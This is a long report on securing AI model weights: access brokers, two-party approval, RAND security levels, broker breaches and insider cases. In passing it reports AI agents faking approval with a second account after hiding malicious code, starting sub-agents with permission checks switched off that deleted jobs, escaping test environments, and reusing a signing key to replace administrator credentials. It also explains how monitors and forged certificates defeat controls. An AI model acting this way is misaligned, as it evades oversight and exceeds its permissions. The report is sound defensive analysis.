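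Anthropic's work on standing access was part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. One of several reasons it gave for the effort was that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls. The effort covered both people and agents, which matters because standing access remains if agents keep permanent accounts after people lose them.

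Outsiders can't easily check how well the controls work. In February, the only redaction in Anthropic's list of ten controls was a note on two-party control. By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the list still had ten controls, but the company had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which. Redacting a weakness is sensible if publishing it would help an attacker, but then readers know that a control exists without knowing how often it fails. An independent reviewer could see the full text, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report and had not done so.

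### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

ASL-3 security aims to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. Anthropic defines a basic insider as one with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It excludes from ASL-3 protection "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

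The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends on access, not skill. An expert hacker in the finance department would be a basic insider, while a new engineer who can request access would be a sophisticated one, even if her colleagues refused every request.

Switching someone to just-in-time access therefore doesn't bring them within the protection. Suppose Anthropic replaces Priya's permanent account with the right to request four hours of access at a time. A thief would have far fewer chances to use her credential, but Priya herself would remain outside the protection because she could request access. To bring her within it, Anthropic would have to remove her right to make those requests.

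The number of people who can request access may matter more to the risk of employee theft than how long each grant lasts. Anthropic doesn't publish that number. If most researchers can request access, the exclusion covers many of the people best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, is inconsistent on this point. One appendix excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to systems that process weights. On that wording, the protection might cover an engineer whose permanent account had been replaced with temporary access on request. But a footnote on the next page repeats the original definition, which excludes her. The footnote is probably the better guide because it defines the term and matches the 2025 definition.

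The exclusion limits what Anthropic claims, but these people are still subject to controls. A malicious engineer would need a colleague's approval, would probably leave a record, and would have to get a very large file past the egress limits. Anthropic's security monitoring also looks for malicious employees. But the company doesn't claim that these measures would stop such an engineer. In the sabotage report, Anthropic concedes that stopping one would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

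That is an honest position, and for now it may be the only realistic one, since engineers have to work on the systems that hold the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* goes further and maintains that no frontier AI developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in making it and can't see inside its competitors' systems.

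Unlike a malicious Priya, criminals who take over her laptop are within the scope of ASL-3, even though they could type exactly the same commands. Much of the difference comes from the second person, who must approve the request. That approver can phone Priya and discover that she never made it, but if Priya is the thief, the call only confirms that the request is hers.

### Staff at other companies

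Anthropic's definition doesn't make clear how to classify the employees of its cloud providers. The company offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff may be able to access the machines that run them.

If a cloud technician with access to those machines counts as an insider, the exclusion applies, and Anthropic does not claim to stop them from stealing the weights. If the technician counts as an outsider, Anthropic's claim is much stronger, because ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams. The weights would then have to be safe from a technician who steals them for a rival, and perhaps from a cloud company that orders the theft itself. All three companies also develop AI models, which gives them a possible motive. Defending against a company that controls the building and the hardware is very difficult, and no approval rule inside Anthropic would stop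 it.

Anthropic separately requires partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, protections against insiders, audit logs and approval of access for model deployments. This makes each partner responsible for controlling its own staff. The requirement doesn't specify whether the protection still holds against a partner's employee who has approved access, or whether a second person must approve a technician's shell access.

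An incident in April 2026 shows how access can pass through a supplier. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which let them use Anthropic's models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They didn't reach any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so the access had gone undetected for nearly all of the two weeks. A key that expired each day would have forced the contractors to exploit the flaw repeatedly, which might have exposed them sooner.

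### What a second person can judge

Comparing two-party control to a two-key vault makes it sound stronger than it is. The vault's second keyholder is there when it opens and can see what the first one takes out. The person who approves Priya's access can go back to work without watching what Priya does with it.

An approver can check whether a run has failed, whether Priya is responsible for it, whether she has asked for the right node, and whether the time she wants is reasonable. They can't check what she will do with the shell, since she may not know which commands she needs until she has seen the fault.

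Anthropic describes the approver as a coworker, a second party or a second employee, but doesn't say what that person must know. A member of Priya's team can tell whether her reason makes sense, but also wants the run working again and may need her approval next week. A security officer has less at stake but may not be able to tell a real fault from an invented one. A company could reasonably require approval from both for access to a finished model.

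The approver must also be a separate person, not just a separate account. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran tests in which some AI agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how one agent hid malicious code in a real bug fix that it submitted to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change. This would be much harder at Anthropic, where an intruder would need a second employee's approved device and physical key, but it shows why approvers' accounts need at least as much protection as requesters'.

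### Approval fatigue

Even a well-informed approver may stop paying attention. Suppose a company's engineers make 100 access requests a week, and one request in ten years is malicious. If ten approvers split the roughly 52,000 requests made in that time equally, each would handle about 5,200, and nine would never see a malicious one. Those nine would have little reason, from experience, to read the next request closely.

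How much this weakens two-party control is unknown. Anthropic doesn't publish how often its approvers refuse a request or how long they spend on one.

The nearest evidence concerns a different kind of approval. Many Anthropic employees use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs commands. If a command isn't on the user's permitted list, Claude Code usually shows it to the user before running it. In the sabotage report, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because users almost never find anything malicious and so become less careful. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

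This is only an analogy. A Claude Code user may see many commands in an afternoon, and wants the agent to finish the user's own task. An approver of access requests sees fewer, knows that weights are at stake, and puts their name to a decision about another person. This should make the approver more careful than the user, but real attacks are rare in both cases, which makes both less careful.

A company could measure how often approvers grant unjustified requests by sending test requests, such as one for access to a node that isn't faulty or one that cites a run that finished last week. The tests would also give approvers a reason to read each request, because some would need to be refused. They wouldn't detect a malicious engineer who has a real fault to repair, because that engineer's request should be approved.

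### Approving a session or reviewing its commands

The second person can review the commands an engineer runs, rather than only approving the session. The reviewer then sees what the engineer actually does. But a four-hour repair may involve hundreds of commands, and a single one can start a script that the reviewer hasn't read. If Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is any guide, people who have to approve every command will soon do so without much thought.

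Anthropic uses AI models for much of this work when the commands come from agents. In February 2026, a supervisor model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. Even with this sampling, it raised about 10,000 flags a week, which made reading every flagged transcript by hand impractical. Other models filtered and summarized the flags, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

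In tests described in the sabotage report, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks that Anthropic designed to be subtle, and 98% to 100% of the attacks in two smaller sets from outside groups. It also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack. These results are encouraging for an early test, but staff didn't revise the attacks in those five transcripts to get past the supervisor, as a determined insider might. Because the supervisor reviews work afterwards, it can help investigators find a theft or a tampered run but can't prevent either.

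Monitoring also fails when it doesn't cover the person or agent involved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

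A second person approving the employee's access beforehand could not have foreseen the old instructions. A check on the agents' commands might have stopped the deletion. Anthropic has since added controls that it believes would very likely have kept the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Automated review can also block a command before it runs. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when an agent is trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A company could build something similar for shells on training nodes, but a false alarm would do more harm there because it could cut off an engineer halfway through a repair.

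A third option is to make the session more predictable. For common faults, Priya could run a diagnostic script that colleagues had already reviewed, instead of opening a shell. The approver would then know exactly what they were allowing. Anthropic already uses a Claude model to check whether code changes do what their authors claim, and it could check these scripts the same way. Engineers would then need the open-ended shell only for unforeseen faults, and approvers might read each request more carefully if there were fewer of them.

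### The cost of stricter control

Every additional check takes time from research. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that security sometimes interferes with productivity but thought creative solutions could limit the effect. Its later work on isolated networks has tested that belief. On such a network, a malicious engineer with an approved shell could still alter a run but would have no connection for sending the weights out.

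Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, records a change in the company's view of isolated networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, but it didn't publish the results. It planned to deploy inference systems, which run finished models for users, in isolated environments "in the near future". It gave no similar timeline for training, which probably needs more open-ended access because engineers keep changing the code and repairing runs.

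The prototypes did not include comparable physical security, because Anthropic prioritised other work. This gap matters more as the company builds its own data centres, since someone with physical access could remove a disk without using the network. In October, Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals for July 2027.

By January 2027, Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI models searching them for suspicious behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". Monitoring these records would address sophisticated insiders more directly than a second approval does, because it would examine what people and agents do after they get access. The schedule is tight because Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline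 for its main security improvements is several months later.

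## What published security standards ask of human access

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses how many of its staff can access model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, suggests maximum numbers, along with rules on approval, monitoring and the tools people may use. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted its recommendations into five security levels. The levels are guidance, and companies can't be certified against them.

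| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee's existing access |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking group on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
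| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND designed the levels to address theft of weights, not tampering, though some measures, such as approval for code changes, would also make tampering harder.

SL3 is easy to confuse with Anthropic's ASL-3, but SL3 should stop even a senior researcher who already has access to sensitive systems, a threat that Anthropic excludes from ASL-3.

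### Permanent accounts at SL1 and SL2

At SL1, a company gives access only to the groups of employees who need it, and logs which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, it keeps weights off laptops and stores its access records where nobody can edit them. The security team frequently removes permissions that people no longer need.

SL2 also requires a hardware security key for every sensitive action, or at least for any action taken more than a short time (such as 60 seconds) after the last check. At that interval, Priya might have to touch her key up to 240 times during a four-hour repair. These repeated checks would hinder an intruder on her laptop much more than Teleport's per-session check.

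SL2 lets everyone on the relevant development team keep permanent access and use it without approval. RAND acknowledges that this level does not address insiders, who are one of the biggest remaining risks.

### No persistent access at SL3

Standing access ends at SL3, where "no one has persistent access" to the weights or the code that controls them. RAND gives this rule one line and two examples: people view code in a browser instead of keeping a copy on a laptop, and they renew their permissions periodically. RAND doesn't specify how often, so a company that renewed permissions twice a year could claim to comply, even though a thief with a copied credential might have six months to use it. RAND also doesn't mention closing sessions that are still open when a permission expires.

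The approval rules are more specific:

- At least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, and the system must not let anyone force an update through.
- Security staff must review each sensitive action before it happens, even if this causes a significant delay.
- Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights.

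Sensitive actions include direct access to weights, so the second rule would probably cover a shell on a training node. If a run hangs at 03:00, Priya would need a security reviewer as well as a colleague who understands the fault. SL2 already requires a security team on call at all hours, so she could ask someone on that team.

SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that restricts output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

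These limits are on the number of people, so an AI agent working under Priya's account would not add to the total. A company that gives agents their own identities would have to decide whether to count them too.

### A shell that cannot copy the weights

SL3's most demanding rule is that even people with approved access may not read the weights directly outside an isolated network, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them. An ordinary shell on a training node often lets its user read the weights. SL3 would therefore rule out Priya's usual shell even if two colleagues had approved it and it closed after four hours.

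RAND suggests three replacements, which would suit the repair of a hung run to different degrees.

| Replacement | How it works | Use for a hung run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed interface | People use only functions that the security team has checked | Limited, because Priya can't predict which commands she will need |
| Restricted output | People run any code on the server, but very little data can leave it | Good, if she can do the analysis on the server |
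| Isolated network | People work freely on machines with no outside connection, in a room that storage devices may not enter or leave | Good, but she has to go to the room |

With restricted output, the server might release 400 kilobytes an hour. If Priya wanted to know what each of 16,384 processes was doing, and each printed four kilobytes, sending all of that to her laptop would take almost a week. She would have to compare the processes on the cluster and send herself only the output from the unusual ones. She might also need new tools, because much of the popular software for debugging and studying models gives full access to the weights.

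This restriction protects weights much better than a four-hour grant. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would compress the weights to four bits each. A one-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight would shrink to 250 gigabytes. If each approved researcher could take out one gigabyte a month, as RAND suggests, a researcher acting alone would need almost 21 years to steal the model.

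The example allowance gives less protection against a group. RAND suggests that as many as 50 accounts could have it. Fifty people working together could take the compressed model in five months, and in a year they could take out 600 gigabytes, or 60% of the size of the original model. RAND's example of a safe total is under 1% of that size. A company would therefore need to limit everyone's combined output to far less than 600 gigabytes a year, as well as limiting each person's output.

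Some of the experts considered output limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits don't prevent tampering, because a saboteur needs to send data in, not out.

### When an attacker can recruit or threaten an employee

RAND asked experts how likely different attackers were to succeed with 38 methods against an average technology company with basic security. For both bribery and extortion, they put the chance at no more than 20% for attackers in SL1 and SL2, between 60% and 80% for the most capable attackers in SL3, and more than 80% for the most capable in SL5. These figures are rough averages, and the experts' opinions about human methods varied widely.

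A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign government or a criminal gang, for example by posing as a campaigner for openness to an engineer who thinks the company is too secretive. Extortion can start with the recruiter asking for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threatening to reveal that the engineer did it.

Time limits and approval are as weak against a recruited engineer as against any other malicious employee. SL3 therefore adds screening every six months for people with access to weights, checks on samples of the data they send and receive, and training for staff in reporting suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports the training, but also suggests that colleagues often notice nothing.

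SL4 requires a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code through which people access the weights. This gives more people a chance to see the change, and stops an intruder who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving it overnight. The wait would also delay an engineer and an approver who had both been recruited by an attacker. SL4 also requires hardware limits on all output from the protected environment, and a screening programme, comparable to the one for US nuclear weapons staff, for people with direct access.

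At SL5, nobody may work on the system alone, a rule much closer to Anthropic's two-key vault. The company also physically protects senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, which makes them harder to threaten.

SL5 also rules out break-glass access. If someone loses the key to the weights, the company has no other way in, and staff may not relax the security rules to repair a system that is down. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

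### Ideas that people can remember

A person with a shell may also see the training code, which can contain methods worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Such techniques are largely why the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

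Expiry times and output limits can't protect an idea once someone has understood it, because that person can explain it to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main measure, which means dividing information so that fewer people know a complete method and fewer machines hold it. The divisions become stricter from the second security level upwards, and formal insider-threat programmes begin at the third.

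For just-in-time access, this makes a grant's scope more important than its duration. If Priya needs only the logs of a hung run, hiding the training code from her protects the method better than cutting her grant from four hours to two. At the top two levels, companies might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would affect their daily work far more than requesting a shell.

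### Outside evaluators

AI companies also give access to outside evaluators, who test whether models have dangerous capabilities and whether their safeguards work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes controls for this access, drawing on the views of 39 experts. The UK think tank RUSI published the paper with support from Google.

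The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to assess general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components where appropriate. But according to Hurel and colleagues, the Code does not define what appropriate access means in practice.

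Hurel and colleagues treat "access persistence" (access that continues after the authorized period) as a separate security risk. They rate the risk as high for people who can reach the computing infrastructure used to train or run a model, because this access is the hardest to detect and revoke. They recommend that developers make credentials expire automatically, and that developers and evaluators agree on an end date in the contract, look for dormant accounts and use a checklist when the work finishes.

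Time limits suit evaluators well because an evaluation can have a planned end date, whereas nobody knows when a training run will next fail. An expiry date would also end access for people who leave the evaluator's staff, which the company may not hear about. Software that removes accounts by checking the company's own directory, as CoreWeave's does, could miss those departures.

The paper gives little evidence that lingering access is dangerous. Its example is a contractor that left its folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone. The paper calls this a misconfiguration and reports no evidence of misuse.

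The same paper describes a better-documented case involving copied weights. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Ending a person's access does not recover weights that have already been copied. Hurel and colleagues also recommend environments from which evaluators cannot export data, which would address this problem more directly.

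The proposals differ most on whether a second person must approve access.

| Proposal | Standing access | Second approver | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 | Allowed for relevant groups | Not required | Not stated |
| RAND, SL2 | Allowed for relevant staff | Not required | Not stated |
| RAND, SL3 | Forbidden | Required for sensitive code and full copies; security staff review other sensitive actions | Periodic renewal, with no interval given |
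| RAND, SL4 | Forbidden | As SL3, plus a 24-hour wait for some code changes | As SL3 |
| RAND, SL5 | Forbidden | As SL4, and a second person must be present | As SL3 |
| Hurel and colleagues | Limited to the evaluation | Not mentioned, though access needs approval | Automatic, with no length given |

The proposals also conflict over third-party access. At SL4, third parties may never access the weights or the protected environment that holds them. The deepest access that Hurel and colleagues describe includes the full weights, which some evaluators may need for a thorough assessment. A company at SL4 could run the evaluators' tests itself and send them the results, but the evaluators would then depend on the company they are assessing.

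## Breaches through the access broker itself

When a company ends standing access for its engineers, as RAND's third level requires, the broker that issues their grants still has permanent power over every node. An intruder who takes over the broker, or steals one of its keys, may not need a grant.

In 2024, intruders stole a key from BeyondTrust, an American company that sells access brokers, and used it to reach computers at the US Treasury Department. The Treasury used BeyondTrust's service to give its office staff remote technical support, not to manage a training cluster, and none of the official accounts mentions AI models. But a training cluster behind a broker has the same structure, in which one service can open sessions on many machines.

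### One key and 17 customers

BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity in one customer's copy of its Remote Support service on 2 December 2024. Three days later, it concluded that the intruders had reached several customers, and it suspended those customers' copies and revoked the stolen key, according to Cybersecurity Dive. BeyondTrust notified the Treasury on 8 December. The U.S. Treasury Department (2024) wrote in a letter to the Senate that the key had let the intruder override the service's security, access staff workstations and read unclassified documents.

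The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes BeyondTrust's findings on how the intruders got that far:

1. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to enter a system in one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts.
2. From there they obtained an API key.
3. The key worked in a separate AWS account, which ran Remote Support.
4. They used it to reset passwords inside customers' copies of the service, which gave them access.

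That one key gave access to 17 customers. *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025) describes an internal Treasury report that said the intruders reached more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files, along with employees' usernames and passwords, but not the department's email or classified systems. They also got into the office that administers US sanctions, according to Government Executive (2025), which cites The Washington Post. In January, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), had no indication that the breach had affected other federal agencies.

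BeyondTrust took three days from the first warning to revoke the key. In that time, an intruder on a training cluster with no egress limit could send out about 32 terabytes at one gigabit per second. The intrusion had probably begun much earlier. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) alleges that Yin Kecheng, a Chinese hacker, was involved in it between about September and December.

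The U.S. Treasury Department blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and its *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) describes Yin as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department, which has charged him, alleges that he hacked for profit and sold data to customers with and without government links. China's foreign ministry called the accusation of state involvement groundless.

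The Treasury breach was probably part of a wider campaign. Microsoft (2025) found that Silk Typhoon, the group investigators blamed for it, had been using keys stolen from privileged access management companies to enter the systems of those companies' customers. Microsoft doesn't name BeyondTrust or the other companies.

### Flaws in the broker's software

A flaw in a broker's software can let an intruder in even if all its keys are safe. In June 2025, Teleport fixed CVE-2025-49825, which let attackers bypass its login checks remotely. Picard (2026), in *How Two Small Bugs Led to a Critical Vulnerability*, calls it Teleport's first critical vulnerability in a decade. Anyone with an ordinary user's certificate could create certificates that Teleport accepted as genuine, including ones with greater permissions.

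The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to a Teleport release note, it affected servers that ran Teleport's SSH agent, OpenSSH servers connected to Teleport, and Teleport's Git proxy. Arghire reports in *Critical Authentication Bypass Flaw Patched in Teleport* that the company updated its cloud customers automatically, but that companies hosting Teleport themselves had to install the fix.

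Teleport's *Critical security patch available, please update immediately* told customers to upgrade both the Proxy and the agents. On a cluster of thousands of servers, that means updating every node, which is work a central broker is supposed to reduce. Teleport also automatically locked some agents that ran vulnerable versions. This protected the nodes, but an engineer who needed one urgently may have had to wait for the update.

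There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-49825* (2025) reproduces the vulnerability record for 18 June 2025, which lists no exploitation, and Arghire quotes the security company Fortinet as having seen none. Both assessments date from soon after the disclosure, but Picard's account, written more than a year later, mentions no attacks either. Attacks may still have gone unnoticed, because a login with a forged certificate might look ordinary in the logs.

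The flaw led Teleport to help commission an outside review of the SSH library its code relies on. The results, published in August 2026, included nine more vulnerabilities. Picard still considers the library well hardened, and says finding such subtle bugs takes intense expert review.

Other brokers had flaws in 2026 too. In February, GCVE (2026) listed one in a Delinea product, with partial technical impact and no recorded exploitation. In June, BeyondTrust disclosed flaws in Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in BeyondTrust Products*, the flaws could let someone without an account bypass access controls in some configurations, or let a user with limited permissions reach data those permissions don't cover. BeyondTrust found the flaws itself, and no exploitation had been confirmed when Cal-CSIC published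 *Multiple Vulnerabilities Impacting BeyondTrusts Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access*.

### Where the standing access goes

Suppose an AI company removes the permanent accounts of 300 engineers and puts a broker in front of its training nodes. Permanent power over the nodes then sits in four places:

- The signing key can create a certificate for any account.
- The policy database determines who may request access and how many people must approve.
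- The broker's administrators can change those policies, and some may be able to sign certificates themselves.
- The identity provider vouches for everyone. An intruder who controls it could log in as Priya to request access and then as two colleagues to approve it, unless the broker separately checks their security keys.

A stolen signing key is especially dangerous because it defeats both expiry and approval. The broker checks for approval before it signs a certificate, but the node checks only the finished certificate. A thief can therefore sign certificates without the broker and choose their contents, including the expiry time.

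| | Priya's certificate | A thief's forged certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Made with the CA's key | Made with the same key |
| Account | `train-debug` | Any account that accepts certificates |
| Expiry | 14:00 today | Any date the thief chooses |
| Permitted source address | The company's network | Anywhere |
| Approval | Two colleagues, before signing | None, and the node can't tell |

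Even if nodes rejected certificates that last longer than four hours, the thief could sign a new one every four hours. Agents did something similar at OpenAI in July 2026, when they used a signing key to replace administrator credentials that had stopped working.

Revoking one forged certificate doesn't help much either, because the thief can make another. The company has to make every node stop trusting the signing key. This also invalidates the engineers' real certificates, so the company needs a new key in place and perhaps an emergency way to reach the nodes that doesn't depend on the old one.

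The key stolen from BeyondTrust was an API key, not a certificate signing key, but its theft had a similar effect. Stricter rules for the Treasury's support staff would probably not have prevented the breach, because the intruders could reset passwords in the system meant to enforce those rules.

### Protecting the broker

There is little public evidence of how well the following defences work against an intruder inside a broker, but their gaps are fairly clear.

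| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the signing key in a hardware module | Copying the key | Using the module through a hijacked broker |
| A separate CA for each cluster | Entering every cluster with one key | Attacks on shared administrators, login systems or software |
| A second approval for policy changes | Weakening the rules alone | Changes that bypass the approval system |
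| Sending logs outside the broker's control | Erasing evidence | The theft itself |
| Nodes that accept connections only from the broker's network | Using a copied key from elsewhere | Connections through the broker |
| Replacing the signing key often | Using a copied key for long | Copying the new key as well |

An intruder who controls the broker for an hour could have a hardware module sign a certificate that lasts for years. To prevent this, a company could put a small, separate program in front of the module to block requests for certificates lasting longer than four hours. The program could also require each approver to sign the request with a physical security key, so that an intruder could not fake an approval just by changing the policy database. Neither measure would have stopped an attack through the Teleport flaw, because nodes accepted certificates that the CA's key had never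 signed.

Separating two systems works only if neither holds a credential for the other. BeyondTrust ran Remote Support in a separate AWS account, but the intruders obtained a key to that account from another one. An AI company with a CA for each cluster could make the same mistake by keeping the administrator credentials for all the CAs on one deployment server.

A requirement for a second approval of policy changes has to apply to programs as well as people. If an administrator needs a colleague's consent to add a user but a script with an API key doesn't, an intruder can avoid the requirement by stealing the key. Administrators who can log in to the broker's machine may also be able to bypass the approval by editing the broker's database directly. Access to that machine therefore needs at least as much protection as access to a training node, and preferably shouldn't go through the same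 broker.

The Treasury credited detailed logs with supporting its response. Logs are less useful if the intruder can reach them, and Microsoft observed Silk Typhoon clearing logs of its own actions. The broker should therefore send its logs to a system where neither it nor its administrators can edit them.

The nodes need to send their login records there too, since a broker has no record of a certificate that someone forged with a stolen signing key. A program can compare the two sets of records and flag any login that used a certificate the broker never issued. A thief could copy the name and serial number from one of Priya's real certificates into a forged one, but OpenSSH also logs a fingerprint of the user's key, which would differ unless the thief had stolen her private key as well.

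The company has to enforce network limits on the node or in the network. A source-address limit inside the certificate is useless because the thief can issue certificates without it. Network limits would do little against a breach like the Treasury's, in which the intruders used the remote-support service itself.

Replacing the signing key every week would give a thief who copied it once at most a week to use it, if every node stopped trusting the old key on time. A node that missed the change might keep accepting forged certificates or reject everyone's new ones. The company would also have to find and delete any accounts the thief had created in the meantime. Microsoft reported that Silk Typhoon created such accounts after getting in with stolen keys.

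### One guarded service or thousands of keys

A company that rejects brokers because of these breaches still needs another way to give engineers access, and standing keys have a poor security record. In 2020, intruders used stolen user credentials to move between European supercomputers.

Standing keys also concentrate power on clusters where any registered key opens every compute node, as on CoreWeave's by default. If 300 engineers have keys to such a cluster, a thief needs only one of them to reach every node. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure) and thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be about 95%. The company can't monitor 300 laptops as closely as a dedicated team can monitor one service.

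The theft of a broker's signing key would still be worse than the theft of one engineer's key. The signing key can give access to administrator accounts, and perhaps to all the company's clusters. It is also worth more effort to steal, so a broker may attract more capable attackers than an engineer's laptop does.

The speed of repairs somewhat supports the case for brokers. *Security Update for Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access* (Elliott, 2023) reports that 95% of affected customers had the fix within a week after BeyondTrust found a critical flaw in 2023. Elliott was a BeyondTrust executive describing his own company's response, and the flaw affected only recent versions. Still, few companies could replace all their standing SSH keys that quickly, since NIST found that many don't know how many they have.

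The BeyondTrust breach gives reasons both for and against self-hosting an access broker. The stolen key affected only the cloud version of Remote Support, according to WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), so customers who hosted the product themselves were not exposed. But BeyondTrust's investigation also found two flaws in its software. The company patched every cloud copy itself, while self-hosted copies stayed vulnerable until their owners updated them, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Vulnerabilities in BeyondTrust Products*. An AI company that can install urgent fixes within hours has good reason to host its own broker, because no supplier's key would then open its clusters, but a company that takes weeks might be safer with the supplier hosting it.

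There seems to be no published comparison of how often intruders get in through brokers versus standing keys. Counting known cases would mislead, because a broker breach can affect many customers at once and attract official investigations, while a company may never notice that someone copied a single key from a laptop. On a cluster where every engineer's key opens every node, a well-guarded broker is probably the better choice, but this rests more on reasoning than on data.

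## Insiders who already had access: the ByteDance and Google cases

An access broker can work as intended and still open a shell for an employee who means harm. In 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging a model training project. At Google, the engineer Linwei Ding spent almost a year copying confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers. If their access had extended to systems that process model weights, both would be among the insiders that Anthropic's ASL-3 security is not designed to stop.

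### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance alleges that a doctoral intern tampered with code in an internal training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). He worked in the commercialization technology team, and ByteDance dismissed him in August.

The intern, Tian Keyu, was doing serious research at ByteDance. Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* lists him as the first of five authors on an image-generation paper that a ByteDance department published with Peking University. Someone in that role probably needs to change training code and run jobs almost every day.

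The ByteDance case became public in October 2024, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had badly damaged the company's large language model. ByteDance said it had dismissed him for "maliciously interfering" with training, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. The company denied that the losses ran to millions of dollars and involved thousands of GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. It also said the interference affected one research project and none of its official projects.

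In November, ByteDance sued its former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), a further 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin) reports that the court accepted the suit, which does not mean it found the claims true. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) calls such a large claim against an intern unusual. The sum is a poor measure of the damage, because a company has reason to give a high estimate of its losses when it sues, just as it has reason to give a low one when it answers rumours about its main model.

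### Testing the controls on the intern

Stricter access rules might have stopped him, but that depends mostly on whether his own research required him to change the code he allegedly tampered with.

Expiry would probably have made little difference. A researcher who trains models every day would renew a four-hour grant every day, and each renewal would look legitimate. Expiry would have helped if he had already finished his work on the project but still had an old permission.

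Requiring him to give a reason for access would have done little if he could truthfully write that he was running an experiment. It would have been more useful to make him name the job and files he needed, because someone could later have compared them with what he changed.

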